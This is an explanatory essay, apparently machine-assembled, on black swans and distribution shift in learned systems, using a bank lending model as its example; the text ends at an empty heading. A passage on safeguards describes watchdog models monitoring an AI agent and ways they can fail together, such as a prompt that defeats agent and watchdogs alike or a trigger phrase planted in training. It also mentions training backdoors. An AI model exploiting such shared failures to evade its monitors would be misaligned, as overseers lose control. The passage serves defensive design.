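# Black swan events and unknown unknowns in learned systems

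## What a black swan is and how a learned system meets one

A black swan is an event that its observer did not foresee and that has very large effects. The name comes from a European belief that all swans were white, which lasted until Dutch sailors saw black ones in Western Australia in 1697. In the 2000s, Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former derivatives trader, made it a general term for events such as wars, market crashes and inventions. Researchers have since applied it to learned systems, which are programs whose behaviour engineers fit to data or feedback instead of writing it out as rules. Because a learned system takes its behaviour from the past, it can fail when the conditions around its decisions change, in ways that nobody who built or ran it had thought of, and sometimes the harm is very large.

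### The turkey and the butcher

*On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to Taleb's book *The Black Swan*, defines a black swan as an event with three properties. First, it lies outside regular expectations, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". Second, its impact is extreme. Third, people afterwards explain it in a way that makes it look predictable, a habit psychologists call hindsight bias. The impact can be welcome, and Taleb's examples include the spread of the Internet as well as the First World War. It also counts as a black swan when an event that everyone expects does not happen.

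The best-known illustration comes from Taleb's *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008). A turkey is fed every day for 1,000 days, and each meal adds to the statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare. On day 1,001 the butcher kills it. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the probability of another good day, after n good days in a row, as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten days that is 11/12, about 92%. After 1,000 days it is 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%, so the turkey's confidence is highest just before it is slaughtered. The arithmetic is correct, but the rule assumes that one unchanging process produces every day. The turkey cannot check that assumption from inside the pen, because its meals are the same whether or not the butcher is coming.

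The turkey's slaughter is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, treats this dependence on the observer as a central property of black swans. He says the attacks of September 11, 2001 were one for the victims but not for the terrorists, and that searching for an "objective" black swan misses the point. The economists Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a Federal Reserve discussion paper, disagree and tie the term to common wisdom. They define a black swan as an event outside human experience that shows the prevailing understanding of the world to be fundamentally wrong, even if some individual had imagined it. They want a definition that regulators can use without asking whose surprise counts. But their own examples suggest that the classification still depends on the observer. They class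 the COVID-19 pandemic as a black swan, and they report that other writers called it grey and that Taleb called it white.

The observer is hard to ignore with learned systems because there are usually several. Taleb mentions a friend who bought a package of subprime loans, arguing that thirty years of history showed the trade was safe. Suppose a bank trains a model on 200,000 car loans made during ten years of economic growth, then uses it to decide who gets the next ones. A recession would not astonish the bank's economists, who have lived through a few, but the model's records contain none. Whether the recession is a black swan depends on whether one asks about the economists, the engineers who built the model, or the managers who trusted it, since one group may have long worried about an event that surprises another.

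### Kinds of not knowing

Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, made a vocabulary for this famous at a press briefing in 2002. In the Rumsfeld Papers' *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld traces it to a commission on missile threats in the late 1990s, whose members worried that intelligence briefers took a lack of information about some activity as a sign that the activity was not happening. The turkey reasons in the same way. Rumsfeld named three categories, and crossing the two words gives a fourth. For the bank they look like this:

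| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **People are aware of it** | Known known: how many past borrowers with steady salaries repaid | Known unknown: next year's unemployment rate |
| **People are not aware of it** | Unknown known: branch staff have heard that a large local employer will close, and the model's engineers have never asked them | Unknown unknown: a possibility that nobody building or running the model has thought of |

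The last cell can only be given an example after the event, when it might read "a government order that closes every restaurant in the country". The unknown known has the least settled meaning of the four. Barth and Schreft describe it as something people grasp by instinct without being aware of it, and leave it out of their scheme. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, redraws the table with the model as the observer and uses this cell for abilities that a model has but its designers have not noticed. In that version, an unknown unknown is a gap in the model's knowledge that the model gives no sign of. The choice of observer matters for the bank because a recession can be missing from everything the model learned and still be a known unknown to the staff.

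Barth and Schreft classify events by their impact and by people's prior awareness of them. Small events are "ducks" regardless of what anyone knew about them. Large events are white swans if people understood them well beforehand, grey swans if people knew of the possibility but understood it poorly, and black swans if people's picture of the world did not include the possibility. Once a black swan has happened, later events of the same class are grey swans.

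An older distinction, from Knight's (1921) *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, separates "risk", which people can measure, from "uncertainty", which they cannot. The book's opening chapter holds that the measurable kind is "not in effect an uncertainty at all", since a business can still plan for it. If 4 borrowers in 100 reliably default, a bank can include the expected loss in its interest rate. Nobody has comparable grounds for estimating the chance that the state will suspend loan payments next spring. Economists now call the unmeasurable kind Knightian uncertainty. It is wider than the unknown unknown because it includes dangers that a bank can name but cannot responsibly assign a probability to.

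A learned model's output does not show whether a case involves risk or uncertainty in Knight's sense. The model returns 0.03 for an applicant who resembles 20,000 earlier borrowers, and it may return the same figure for one who resembles none of them. Both figures look like Knight's risk, but only the first is based on the record of similar cases that the term requires.

### What the bank's test score covers

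The bank starts from its records. Each one holds what the applicant put on the form (income, occupation, debts, years at the address), written x, and what happened to the loan, written y, with 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The model is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights w, and it turns a form into an estimated probability of default, f_w(x). A loss function ℓ attaches a penalty to each estimate, larger the further the estimate lies from the outcome. A training program then nudges the weights again and again to bring down the average penalty over the n records:

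L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This formula depends only on the records. If builders repaid their loans during a housing boom, the weights will favour builders, but nothing in the formula will represent the boom. The training distribution is the range of situations the records came from and how often each occurred. For a lender, it is narrower than it looks, because the bank learned the outcome only for people it lent to.

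Before training, the bank sets aside 40,000 of the loans at random, and it later tests the trained model on them. Suppose the model predicts the wrong outcome for 4.2%. With so many loans, the sampling error is only about 0.2 percentage points either way, so the bank can be confident that the model would do about as well on other loans from the same pool. The random draw justifies this confidence only for that pool, because the held-back loans come from the same branches and the same ten good years as the rest. The 0.2-point margin does not account for the chance that next year's applicants will come from a different pool.

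### Four ways for the bank's world to change

Statisticians write the training distribution as a product, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) is how often each kind of form turns up and P(y | x) is how often people with that form default. Either factor can differ between training and use. Any such difference is called distribution shift, and the loan model can encounter several kinds.

The mix of loan applicants can change after a model is trained. Suppose that 1% of the borrowers in the records were self-employed, and that the model gets 4% of salaried borrowers wrong and 20% of the self-employed, because it had few examples of them. The overall error is 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 20, or about 4.2%. Then the bank opens a website, and the self-employed become 30% of its customers. The error more than doubles to 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 20, or 8.8%, although the model and the behaviour of each group are the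 same. Valdenegro-Toro calls a change in the inputs feature shift and illustrates it with a program that learned from photographs of dogs and must then recognise drawings of them. A bank can at least detect this kind of change by monitoring its application forms.

A different problem arises when the same income no longer carries the same risk of default. During the growth years, 3 in 100 electricians with a certain salary default, because an electrician who loses one job finds another within weeks. In a recession, finding the next job takes a year, and 15 in 100 default. The information on their forms is the same as before, so the model still estimates 3%, and the bank finds out months later, when the payments stop. Valdenegro-Toro's notes include similar medical examples. A cough meant something different during the COVID-19 pandemic than before it, and a mosquito bite is a worse sign in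 some African regions than in Europe.

The names for these changes are inconsistent. The notes call the cough example "label shift", though many researchers would call it concept shift. The notes reserve "concept shift" for cases where the label itself changes meaning, as "soda" and "pop" do between regions. Similarly, if a regulator redefines loan default as one missed payment instead of three, the same borrower can get a different label.

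Now suppose the government closes all restaurants, and an owner applies for a loan with ten years of steady profit followed by a month of no income. This is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything the training distribution would produce. The model still returns a number, but that number depends on chance details of how it was fitted. In the old records, last month's income and the ten-year average nearly always agreed, so a model that relied on last month's income would have earned the same test score as one that relied on the average. For the restaurant owner, one might return 60% and the other 3%. Taleb's *The Fourth Quadrant* makes the general point that many distributions fit the same observations, and each extrapolates differently beyond them.

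One of the two models may happen to be right about the owner, so Valdenegro-Toro's claim that failure in such territory is "almost guaranteed" seems too strong. Still, the bank's data give it no grounds for choosing between them. A model may also have no output for what happens. If the same government lets borrowers suspend their payments, many loans will end the year neither repaid nor in default, but the model can only predict one of those two outcomes. Engineers call this the closed-set assumption, because the program assumes that every case belongs to a category it has learned. A program that learned to tell cats from dogs, for example, will label any other animal as one or the other.

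The last change is in how much the bank loses on a default, while the forms and the behaviour of borrowers stay the same. Suppose the bank earns $1,000 on a loan that the customer repays and loses $4,000 on a default, after it has repossessed and sold the car. Lending is profitable on average when (1 − p) × 1,000 > p × 4,000, which holds for any probability of default p below 20%. An applicant at 15% earns the bank an average of 850 − 600 = $250. If used-car prices collapse and the loss on a default rises to $9,000, the same applicant brings 850 − 1,350, an average loss of $500, and the cut-off should fall to 10%. If the bank leaves it at 20%, the system will go on approving loans that lose money on average.

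Everything the engineers normally check would look normal. The applicants are the same sort of people, 15 in 100 of them still default, and the model's estimates are as accurate as on the day of the test. The change is in the context, which is the set of conditions that determine what an input means and what consequences an action has. The price of a second-hand car was always part of the context, but it never became an input because it hardly moved during ten years of growth. Like the calendar in the turkey example, it was missing from the data, so more data of the same kind would not help.

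### What is and is not a black swan

These changes need not be black swans. Some are small, and others are planned, such as the change in a bank's customers when it opens a website. People often confuse black swans with related ideas.

Calling an event rare means only that it happens infrequently. If one borrower in 1,000 defaults after twenty spotless years, the bank has about 200 such cases on file and can price the risk. Barth and Schreft point out that a "tail event" must lie in the tail of some distribution, whereas a black swan shows that the supposed distribution is wrong. Taleb likewise distinguishes black swans from grey swans, which are rare and consequential but fit a known statistical pattern. A heavy tail, in which a few cases can make up much of the total loss, makes a surprise more costly but is not itself a surprise.

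A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can be slow, mild and predictable, as when a shop's sales model reaches the Christmas season. A deliberate attack requires an opponent who looks for the model's mistakes. For example, a car dealer might submit hundreds of trial loan applications to a bank, discover which job title gets approved, and coach customers to use it. The rate at which honest applicants trigger those mistakes then no longer predicts how often they will occur. The bank may experience the result as a black swan, but the dealer planned it and won't be surprised.

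A black swan is an event that surprises a particular observer and has very large effects. Suppose restaurant closures, suspended payments and a fall in car prices together ruin a bank. If nobody at the bank had considered anything of the sort, the event is a black swan for the bank. If its risk department already had a memo describing such an event, the bank was unprepared, which is a different failing with a different remedy.

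The term entered machine-learning safety largely through *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). The paper divided robustness into "Black Swans" and "Adversaries", which separated unpredictable accidents from crafted attacks. One of its examples was the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and erased about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. Another was the stop sign, which a self-driving car may meet tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. The paper uses black swans, long tails and unknown unknowns almost interchangeably, but the stop signs hardly qualify as black swans by Taleb's definition, since anyone who can list them has foreseen them. They are known gaps, and engineers complain that there are too many to close one at a time.

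Later usage has drifted further. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI safety, calls black swans inevitable in complex AI systems and defines one as a large gap between how well a course of action should do according to the system's model of the world and how well it actually does. This definition is precise, but it ignores what people expected, so a gap that the engineers had predicted exactly would still count.

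### Three views and five questions

There are three competing views of black swans. Taleb argues that nobody can model the unforeseeable, so it is sensible to limit the harm it can do. A second view is that sufficiently broad training makes new situations familiar, because what is new to a narrowly trained model resembles something in a broadly trained model's data. A third is that people could have foreseen most so-called black swans. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), an essay that uses finance as one of its cases, refers to "the myth of black swans" and attributes large crashes to identifiable self-amplifying mechanisms.

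Five questions divide them. One is whether a learned system can recognise its own ignorance. A loan model that could do so would pass the restaurant owner to a human being even if nobody had imagined the closures. Another is whether good performance carries over to a changed context, and the second view depends on the answer. The third is whether anyone can forecast rare failures from tests of a practical size. If not, a clean record is about as uninformative as the turkey's. The fourth is why one changed condition can do so much more harm than the ordinary errors before it, and whether limits set in advance could contain that harm. The last is whether anyone at the time had the information to foresee the failures already on record.

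## The view that the unforeseeable cannot be modelled

Even a learner that reasons perfectly from its data has to add an assumption that the data do not contain. This makes the case for Taleb's view stronger than the turkey story suggests, since the turkey is a naive learner.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A learner has to find a rule that turns any whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in the same range. It has seen three examples: 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8, and 11 gives 11. One rule that fits is

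f₁(x) = x

and another is

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

where the arithmetic wraps round at 19, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12. At 4, 8 and 11 one of the brackets is zero, so the added product vanishes and the two rules agree. At 0 the product is (−4)(−8)(−11) = −352, which wraps round to 9. The first rule therefore predicts 0 and the second predicts 9, and the three examples give no reason to prefer either. A fourth example would eliminate one of them, but other pairs would take their place for as long as any input remained unseen.

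Most people choose f₁ because it looks simpler. Statisticians apply this preference more carefully by favouring small families of rules, since a rule from a small family is less likely to fit the data by luck. The straight lines a₁x + a₀ form a family of 19 × 19 = 361 rules, whereas there are 130,321 cubics. But f₂ also belongs to a family of 361 rules, x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which looks contrived only to someone who already finds straight lines more natural. Preferring straight lines can also mislead, because a line is a poor fit for some rules that are easy to state, such as "round down to the nearest ten".

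### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

The same counting works for any learner. Suppose a loan form has three yes-or-no questions, so there are eight possible sets of answers. A rule labels each set "repays" or "defaults", which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Once the bank knows the right label for five sets, 2³ = 8 rules still fit. For each of the other three sets, four of those rules predict default and four predict repayment.

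With n inputs, k possible outputs and m inputs already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit the data, and exactly one in k of them gives any particular answer at an unseen input. If all rules are equally likely, no learning method beats guessing on unseen inputs, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. For yes-or-no problems, every learner has an expected accuracy of 50% on those inputs.

Experience with other problems does not remove this difficulty. Even if straight lines worked on the last hundred problems, "straight lines will work on the next one" is also a rule that goes beyond the data. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature carries a fixed rule and survives the day if its answer to that day's number matches f₁. After three days, all the survivors answer correctly for 4, 8 and 11. If the population began as an even mix of every possible rule, one survivor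 in 19 gets through the fourth day, the same rate as chance.

The standard reply is that not all rules are equally likely in the real world. If they were, as *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out, a thousand years of blue skies would leave a green sky tomorrow just as probable as a blue one. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are biased towards rules that share it. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) adds a guarantee that a model's expected error on new cases is at most its training error plus a term that shrinks as the model becomes easier to compress. Large networks tend to find compressible rules, so they can be very flexible and still do well on new data.

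This reply defeats the theorem as an argument against learning in general. It helps less with black swans, because the guarantee, like the bank's test score, covers only new cases from the same source as the old ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also objects that a preference for simple functions is a substantive assumption about which models are good, and that what counts as simple depends on the language of description. And simplicity often fails to decide between models. The bank's two models for the restaurant owner, one relying on last month's income and the other on the ten-year average, are about equally simple.

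Ebtekar and colleagues propose preferring the rule that is shortest to state given all the information the learner can already reach. No computer can do this exactly, but they prove that another predictor can outperform the ideal version only to the extent that its own program already contains information about the data. If the bank's records contain nothing about a government closing restaurants, a model that predicts the closures must have got its information elsewhere. This supports Taleb's pessimism about the bank's model, but it is equally a reason to give a learner more information, as advocates of broad training recommend.

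### Closed worlds and open ones

For Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, the trouble lies in the way researchers set their problems. Their main target is reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The usual description of its task, a Markov decision process, consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, fixed probabilities of moving from one situation to the next, and a reward for each step. The agent looks for the policy, or way of acting, with the highest average value of

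G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the Rs are successive rewards and γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1.

Several features of this set-up assume a closed world. The probabilities are fixed and are the same in use as in training. The discount gives the distant future almost no weight. With γ = 0.99, a loss of a million points 1,000 steps from now counts about as much as a loss of 43 points today. Training usually runs in separate episodes, each with a fresh start, so a robot can gain a little speed by wearing out its motors and lose no reward for the wear. Because the agent maximises an average, it treats a taxi that arrives in 40 minutes give or take 5 the same as one that arrives in 40 give or take 20. Some algorithms maximise the long-run average reward instead of the discounted sum, but they often assume that the agent can recover from any mistake.

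Researchers have relaxed each of these assumptions in some variant. Lehman and colleagues respond that the variants leave the difficulty to the experimenter. One variant lets the probabilities vary, but only within ranges a person has specified. Meta-learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it picks up new ones quickly, but a person chooses the range of tasks. The agent mostly learns to identify which familiar kind of task it faces and then apply a solution it has already practised.

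Lehman and colleagues' boldest claim is that preparing for anticipated risks can make unanticipated ones worse. Suppose engineers train a flight planner on simulated headwinds that add up to 8% to the fuel an aircraft burns, and score it on cost. The best plan carries exactly 8% spare fuel, because extra weight costs money. That is enough for the headwinds, but if the destination airport closes without warning, the planner does worse than an old rule of thumb of carrying 20%. Lehman and colleagues also mention spare fuel, and their historical example is the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007. Lenders had optimised against a model in which defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated.

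The mechanism is plausible, but the paper illustrates it without testing it experimentally. Optimisation does harm where it removes slack that happened to protect against something else, and this need not happen every time. The 8% reserve, for example, would also help with a short diversion that nobody had simulated.

In a second example, an agent has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap, and then finds an unknown species whose measurements fall among the edible ones. A neural network will probably classify it as edible, but a sensible forager would leave it alone. The paper argues that software that flags the mushroom as new would not be enough, because the right response to novelty depends heavily on the circumstances. However, the forager's caution also rests on knowing that some mushrooms are deadly and that a person can survive missing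 a meal.

Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect varied problems, add the ones they can imagine, train a single policy until it stops improving, and release it. The alternative, "diversify-and-filter", keeps producing different ways of coping and lets events eliminate the ones that fail. Markets, science and evolution work roughly like this. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and thrived there. Their ancestors had never encountered these waters, but the lineage had survived a very long series of other surprises.

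Evolution looks better in this comparison than it should, because nobody counts the species that arrived in a ballast tank and died. Even a long record of survival didn't protect the trilobites, which lasted more than 200 million years before predators and better-adapted species drove them into decline. Evolution also had to start with some kind of bias, as the toy population showed. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules form simple computing devices more readily than complicated ones, so nature's starting mix favoured simple rules. Filtering also needs many candidates, and it is practical only where losing most of them is tolerable. A bank could try ten lending models on small batches of loans, but a country could hardly try ten ways of running its only power grid.

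The paper acknowledges that scaling is "an incredibly powerful paradigm", that the failures of current models are a moving target, and that no known method yet achieves what it proposes. It tentatively suggests that researchers could train many different policies on ordinary conditions and discard those that fail on unusual test cases, or feed a language model its training text in date order, so that competing versions repeatedly encounter later text they have not seen. A person or another model would still have to invent the unusual test cases, whereas the dated text has the advantage of containing real surprises.

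### Friedman's objection

The economist Milton Friedman thought Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty was invalid. In a passage that Lehman and colleagues quote, he proposes treating people as if they "assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". This proposal has some merit, because someone who would take a bet at 100 to 1 but refuse it at 10 to 1 has revealed something like a probability, however little they know about the subject.

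The answer depends on what counts as "conceivable". A cave dweller has no concept of a computer, and so has no basis for estimating the year in which someone will invent the graphics processor. The paper borrows a similar example from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Before the wheel existed, nobody could give the probability of its invention, because describing the event would have meant inventing the wheel. A neural network returns a probability for any input, but, as with the restaurant owner, there is no theoretical reason to expect a sensible one when the input is far from the training data.

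A defender of Friedman could reserve some probability for "something else". For example, the bank could assign a 2% annual probability to a disaster that appears on none of its lists. This is coherent and perhaps wise, but no record of similar cases supports the 2%, and the bank cannot calculate an expected loss without knowing what the disaster would cost. It also cannot use the figure to decide which applicants to refuse. About all it can do is hold more money in reserve, which is roughly what Taleb would advise.

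### The fourth quadrant

Taleb sorts decisions by whether the outcome depends only on an event happening or also on its size, and by whether the sizes have thin or heavy tails. Body weight has thin tails and wealth has heavy ones, so adding the heaviest person on the planet to a group of 1,000 barely changes the group's total weight, but adding Bill Gates multiplies its total wealth many thousands of times.

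| | Only whether it happens matters | Its size matters too |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | A casino bet: statistics work very well | The weight of passengers in a lift: statistics work, with some care |
| **Heavy tails** | A fixed $100 bet that car prices will halve: a mistake about extremes costs little | The fourth quadrant, such as a bank's losses in a crash: statistics are unreliable |

Taleb's *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, submitted as testimony to the US House of Representatives, includes a paper with figures for the fourth quadrant, based on daily prices for 43 economic variables. Kurtosis, one measure of how heavy the tails are, adds up the fourth powers of the price changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, the largest of 10,000 days would contribute about 0.6% of the sum. For silver, a single day in 46 years contributed 94%, and for the S&P 500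 share index, a single day in 56 years contributed 79%. Because these estimates of kurtosis depend so much on one day, they are a poor guide to the next few decades.

Large events also have no typical size. Price rises of more than 5 times the average deviation averaged 6.5 times that deviation, while those of more than 20 times averaged 36 times, although there were only six of them. This undermines the common practice of testing a bank against a crisis of one assumed size.

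Under a power law, small errors in measuring the tail produce large errors in the estimated chance of an extreme loss. Suppose the chance of a loss more than x times some baseline is x^(−α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. The chance of a loss more than 100 times the baseline is then 1 in 10,000 if α is 2, but 1 in a million if α is 3. Taleb finds that the average error in measuring α, across some 40,000 estimates from economic data, is more than 1. Such data therefore can't distinguish the two cases, although the loss is a hundred times as likely in one as in the other.

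A good record of yes-or-no forecasts is little help with unforeseeable events. Taleb (2019) argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that such forecasts are not particularly prone to model error, whereas real gains and losses are. Taleb wrote in an earlier essay that many people predicted the First World War but nobody predicted its magnitude.

Taleb's advice is to leave the fourth quadrant. People cannot change how the world distributes its shocks, but they can change what the shocks do to them. If contracts or limits keep the payoff f(x) between a floor L and a ceiling H, the expected payoff depends on

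∫ f(x) p(x) dx, taken from L to H

and the shape of the probabilities p(x) beyond those limits no longer matters. An investor who keeps 90% of a portfolio in Treasury bills and puts 10% into wild bets can lose the 10% and little else, whatever α turns out to be. Spare capacity has a similar effect. On one day in August 2007 the investment bank Goldman Sachs handled 24 times its average volume of transactions, and Taleb asks whether 29 times would have broken the system.

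The testimony goes further and argues that a bad risk estimate is worse than none, because people rely on numbers even when they know the numbers are meaningless. German judges who rolled dice before sentencing gave 50% longer sentences after a high roll. In a study closer to finance, people took more risk when an answer came from a complicated formula than when the same answer came from a simple one. These results make the worry reasonable, though neither measures the effect of risk models inside a bank.

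Limiting exposure requires some knowledge, though less than forecasting does. An investor who relies on Treasury bills to limit losses must be right that they will hold their value in a crisis. The limit must also apply to total exposure. Taleb notes that an insurer can cap every claim and still face so many claims at once that the cap hardly helps. Limits also cover only the exposures that somebody has listed. A limit on car loans, for example, does not protect a bank from a fine if its lending model turns out to break the law. Finally, somebody has to decide where to set the limit. A bank that lends nothing avoids losses from borrowers but is of no use to them, so it needs some estimate of what might happen to decide how much it can lend without risking ruin.

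### What the safeguards need to know

Engineers can apply the same thinking to a learned system, for example through fault tolerance, which means building a system so that the failure of one part does not bring down the whole. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a car's brakes. Brake cables may snap too rarely for it to happen in testing, but some cable will snap once there are enough cars on the road, so designers give each wheel an independent brake. Similarly, developers can set "watchdog" models to check an AI agent's actions, so that three models have to misbehave together before anything terrible happens. If each fails once in 1,000 occasions and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion occasions.

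Developers can use fault tolerance without knowing why a model might fail. They need to know how often each model fails, which they can monitor, and that nothing makes the models fail together, since a common cause would remove most of the benefit. Clymer and colleagues propose listing the possible shared causes and ruling out each one. Their list includes similar training data, a user's prompt that defeats both the agent and its watchdogs, and a trigger phrase planted in training. They describe the list as probably incomplete and expect such lists to be reliable only if conditions in use are not extremely different from those in testing, so they want developers to widen a system's use in stages. But developers can't control how quickly a recession or a pandemic changes those conditions. Fault tolerance is therefore a good defence against an unforeseen fault in one component, but a weaker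 one against an unforeseen event that affects them all.

A second safeguard restricts what any one system may do. The bank could let its model approve loans of up to $40,000 each and $2 million a day, with no power to change those limits. Setting them again doesn't require predicting why the model would go wrong, but it does require knowing which of its actions can do harm and measuring that harm in a way that a simple rule can check. Money lent is easy to count, but the harm from medical advice is hard to measure. The limits must also hold when a system is capable enough to look for ways round them. Clymer and colleagues would have a "red team" of testers look for such ways first, but they doubt that the team could keep up with systems more capable than people.

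An automatic halt stops the system when a measurement crosses a threshold. This works if the measurement moves before most of the damage is done. Missed payments would be a poor trigger for the bank, because they appear months after the loans that caused them. The resale price of used cars would be better, but the bank would have had to think of it in advance. Cruder measures, such as the number of approvals in a day or the total money lost, need less foresight because many different failures would affect them. But some failures have no early signs. Clymer and colleagues warn that models which fail together could cause a catastrophe without any earlier rise in small errors.

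When a system halts, the people and machines that relied on it still need a way to carry on. *Position* recommends fallback modes and a return to an earlier safe state. The bank can hand its applications to human staff, provided it still employs people who know how to judge them. An aircraft cannot safely shut down in flight, and a self-driving car can stop safely on a quiet street but not on a level crossing. The designer has to choose a state that will be safe in conditions they have not imagined. Simple defaults probably have the best chance of working. Lehman and colleagues describe toads that try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones, and mice that fear open spaces. These animals presumably often flee when there is no threat, but that does them far less harm than failing once to flee from a predator.

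The most ambitious remedy is antifragility, Taleb's word for the property of gaining from shocks. Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, gives it a mathematical definition in terms of regret, which is the total cost of what a system did minus the cost of what would have been best at each moment:

R = Σ ℓₜ(aₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(uₜ)

Here ℓₜ(a) is the loss from action a at time t, aₜ is the system's action, and uₜ is the action to compare it with. On this definition, a system is antifragile if its regret R grows less than in proportion to V, the amount of change in its surroundings. If R were equal to √V, for instance, four times as much change would only double the regret. That would be valuable, but it is weaker than the name implies, because total regret still rises with every additional change, even though regret per change falls.

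If the best action changes unpredictably, no method can follow it, and mathematicians have proved lower bounds on regret for such cases. Jin responds that real environments have structure, such as smoothness or hidden causes, which is the same reply that others make to the no-free-lunch theorem. Jin also acknowledges that a model that assumes smooth, predictable change may exclude black swans.

A system must also survive shocks to learn from them. Jin would expose systems to disturbance only within safety limits, in simulations and small trials where failures are recoverable, but someone then has to know beforehand which failures those are. *Position*, which Jin co-wrote, defines a system as antifragile if the gap between its decisions and the best available ones shrinks over time as its developers revise their picture of the world. It acknowledges that designing such methods is an unsolved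 problem for high-stakes uses, where catastrophes are too rare to provide much feedback.

### Whether black swans are inevitable

*Position* argues that black swans are inevitable by comparing the true Markov decision process with a distorted version that the agent or its developers believe in. The comparison focuses on the gap between the best policy and the chosen one. One theorem shows that there is no gap in trivial worlds, those with only two situations or a single step. Another states that in worlds with at least three situations and two steps, "one can construct" a distorted version in which the policy that looks best is disastrous.

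That proves that black swans are possible, but not that they are inevitable. A distortion can also be harmless, for example if the agent misjudges a situation it would never enter. To show that black swans must happen, the paper would have to show that real systems have harmful distortions.

A further result puts a minimum on the gap, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion. In one example, the chosen policy is at least 40 points worse in reality than it looks. It looks at most 5 points better than the truly best policy, which the agent misjudges by at most 10. The agent therefore loses at least 40 − 5 − 10 = 25 points. The arithmetic is correct, but the result assumes the 40-point error from the start. The true and distorted versions also share the same set of situations, so an unknown unknown can appear in this mathematics only as a situation already in that set, with a probability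 close to zero.

The paper's historical evidence is better. Researchers discovered that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it, then that such attacks worked on physical objects, and then that an attacker could plant a hidden trigger during training. Each attack seemed unlikely or impractical until someone demonstrated it, and assuming that no more will be found would be rash. Small risks also accumulate. An event with a 1% chance each year has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century, if nothing people learn in the meantime reduces the yearly chance.

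All this makes further surprises almost certain. Whether they become black swans depends on how much harm they do, and so partly on how much people have staked on the system. If the bank had limited its car lending to a sum it could afford to lose, the fall in used-car prices might still have surprised everyone at the bank, but it would not have ruined it.

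## The view that broad training makes new situations familiar

Advocates of broad training can argue that whether a situation is new depends on what the learner has already met, so broader training should leave fewer new situations. Taleb's turkey had records from only one pen. Records from a thousand farms would have included many slaughters, and a turkey that learned from them would have had good reason to expect its own. Similarly, the bank could use loan records from thirty countries over eighty years, which would contain dozens of recessions, collapses in car prices, and probably one or two cases of a government suspending debts.

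### The bitter lesson

Historical support for this view comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). *The Bitter Lesson* concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, with the help of self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs that contained facts about words and the human vocal tract. In each case, built-in knowledge helped at first but later held back progress. Sutton argues that because the world is endlessly complex, designers should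 build in only the methods for discovering that complexity.

Sutton doesn't discuss black swans, but his argument extends easily to them. Engineers who list hazards leave out the ones they haven't thought of, which are the unknown unknowns. A system that learns from a vast record of the world can pick up regularities that nobody on the team listed. The board games are weak evidence for this because their rules never change and a program can generate unlimited, perfectly accurate practice. Speech and vision are closer to the conditions on a road.

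Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, has followed the lesson only in part. According to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the driverless car industry began with separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights. Waymo has since merged them into a few large models, so that the models learn from data what is relevant. But its cars still use lidar (which measures distance with lasers), radar and detailed maps, and a separate safety system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law.

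### New scenes from familiar parts

No data set can cover every situation, so the case for broad training also depends on how a model handles the situations its data misses. Suppose a car's training includes 50 kinds of object, 20 ways of moving, 10 kinds of weather and 10 road layouts. These 90 parts can form 50 × 20 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 combinations. The training data may not include a mattress sliding off a truck in fog, but if the model has learned about mattresses, sliding loads and fog separately, it may still brake in time.

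Image models recombine familiar concepts less well than the argument requires. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, a 2025 paper, controlled which combinations of concepts the models saw in training, then tested them on the rest. Accuracy dropped by between 27% and 95% on the unseen combinations. More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem, but a greater variety of combinations helped a lot. The argument from familiar parts therefore depends on training data being varied, not just large.

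### More data, and harder data

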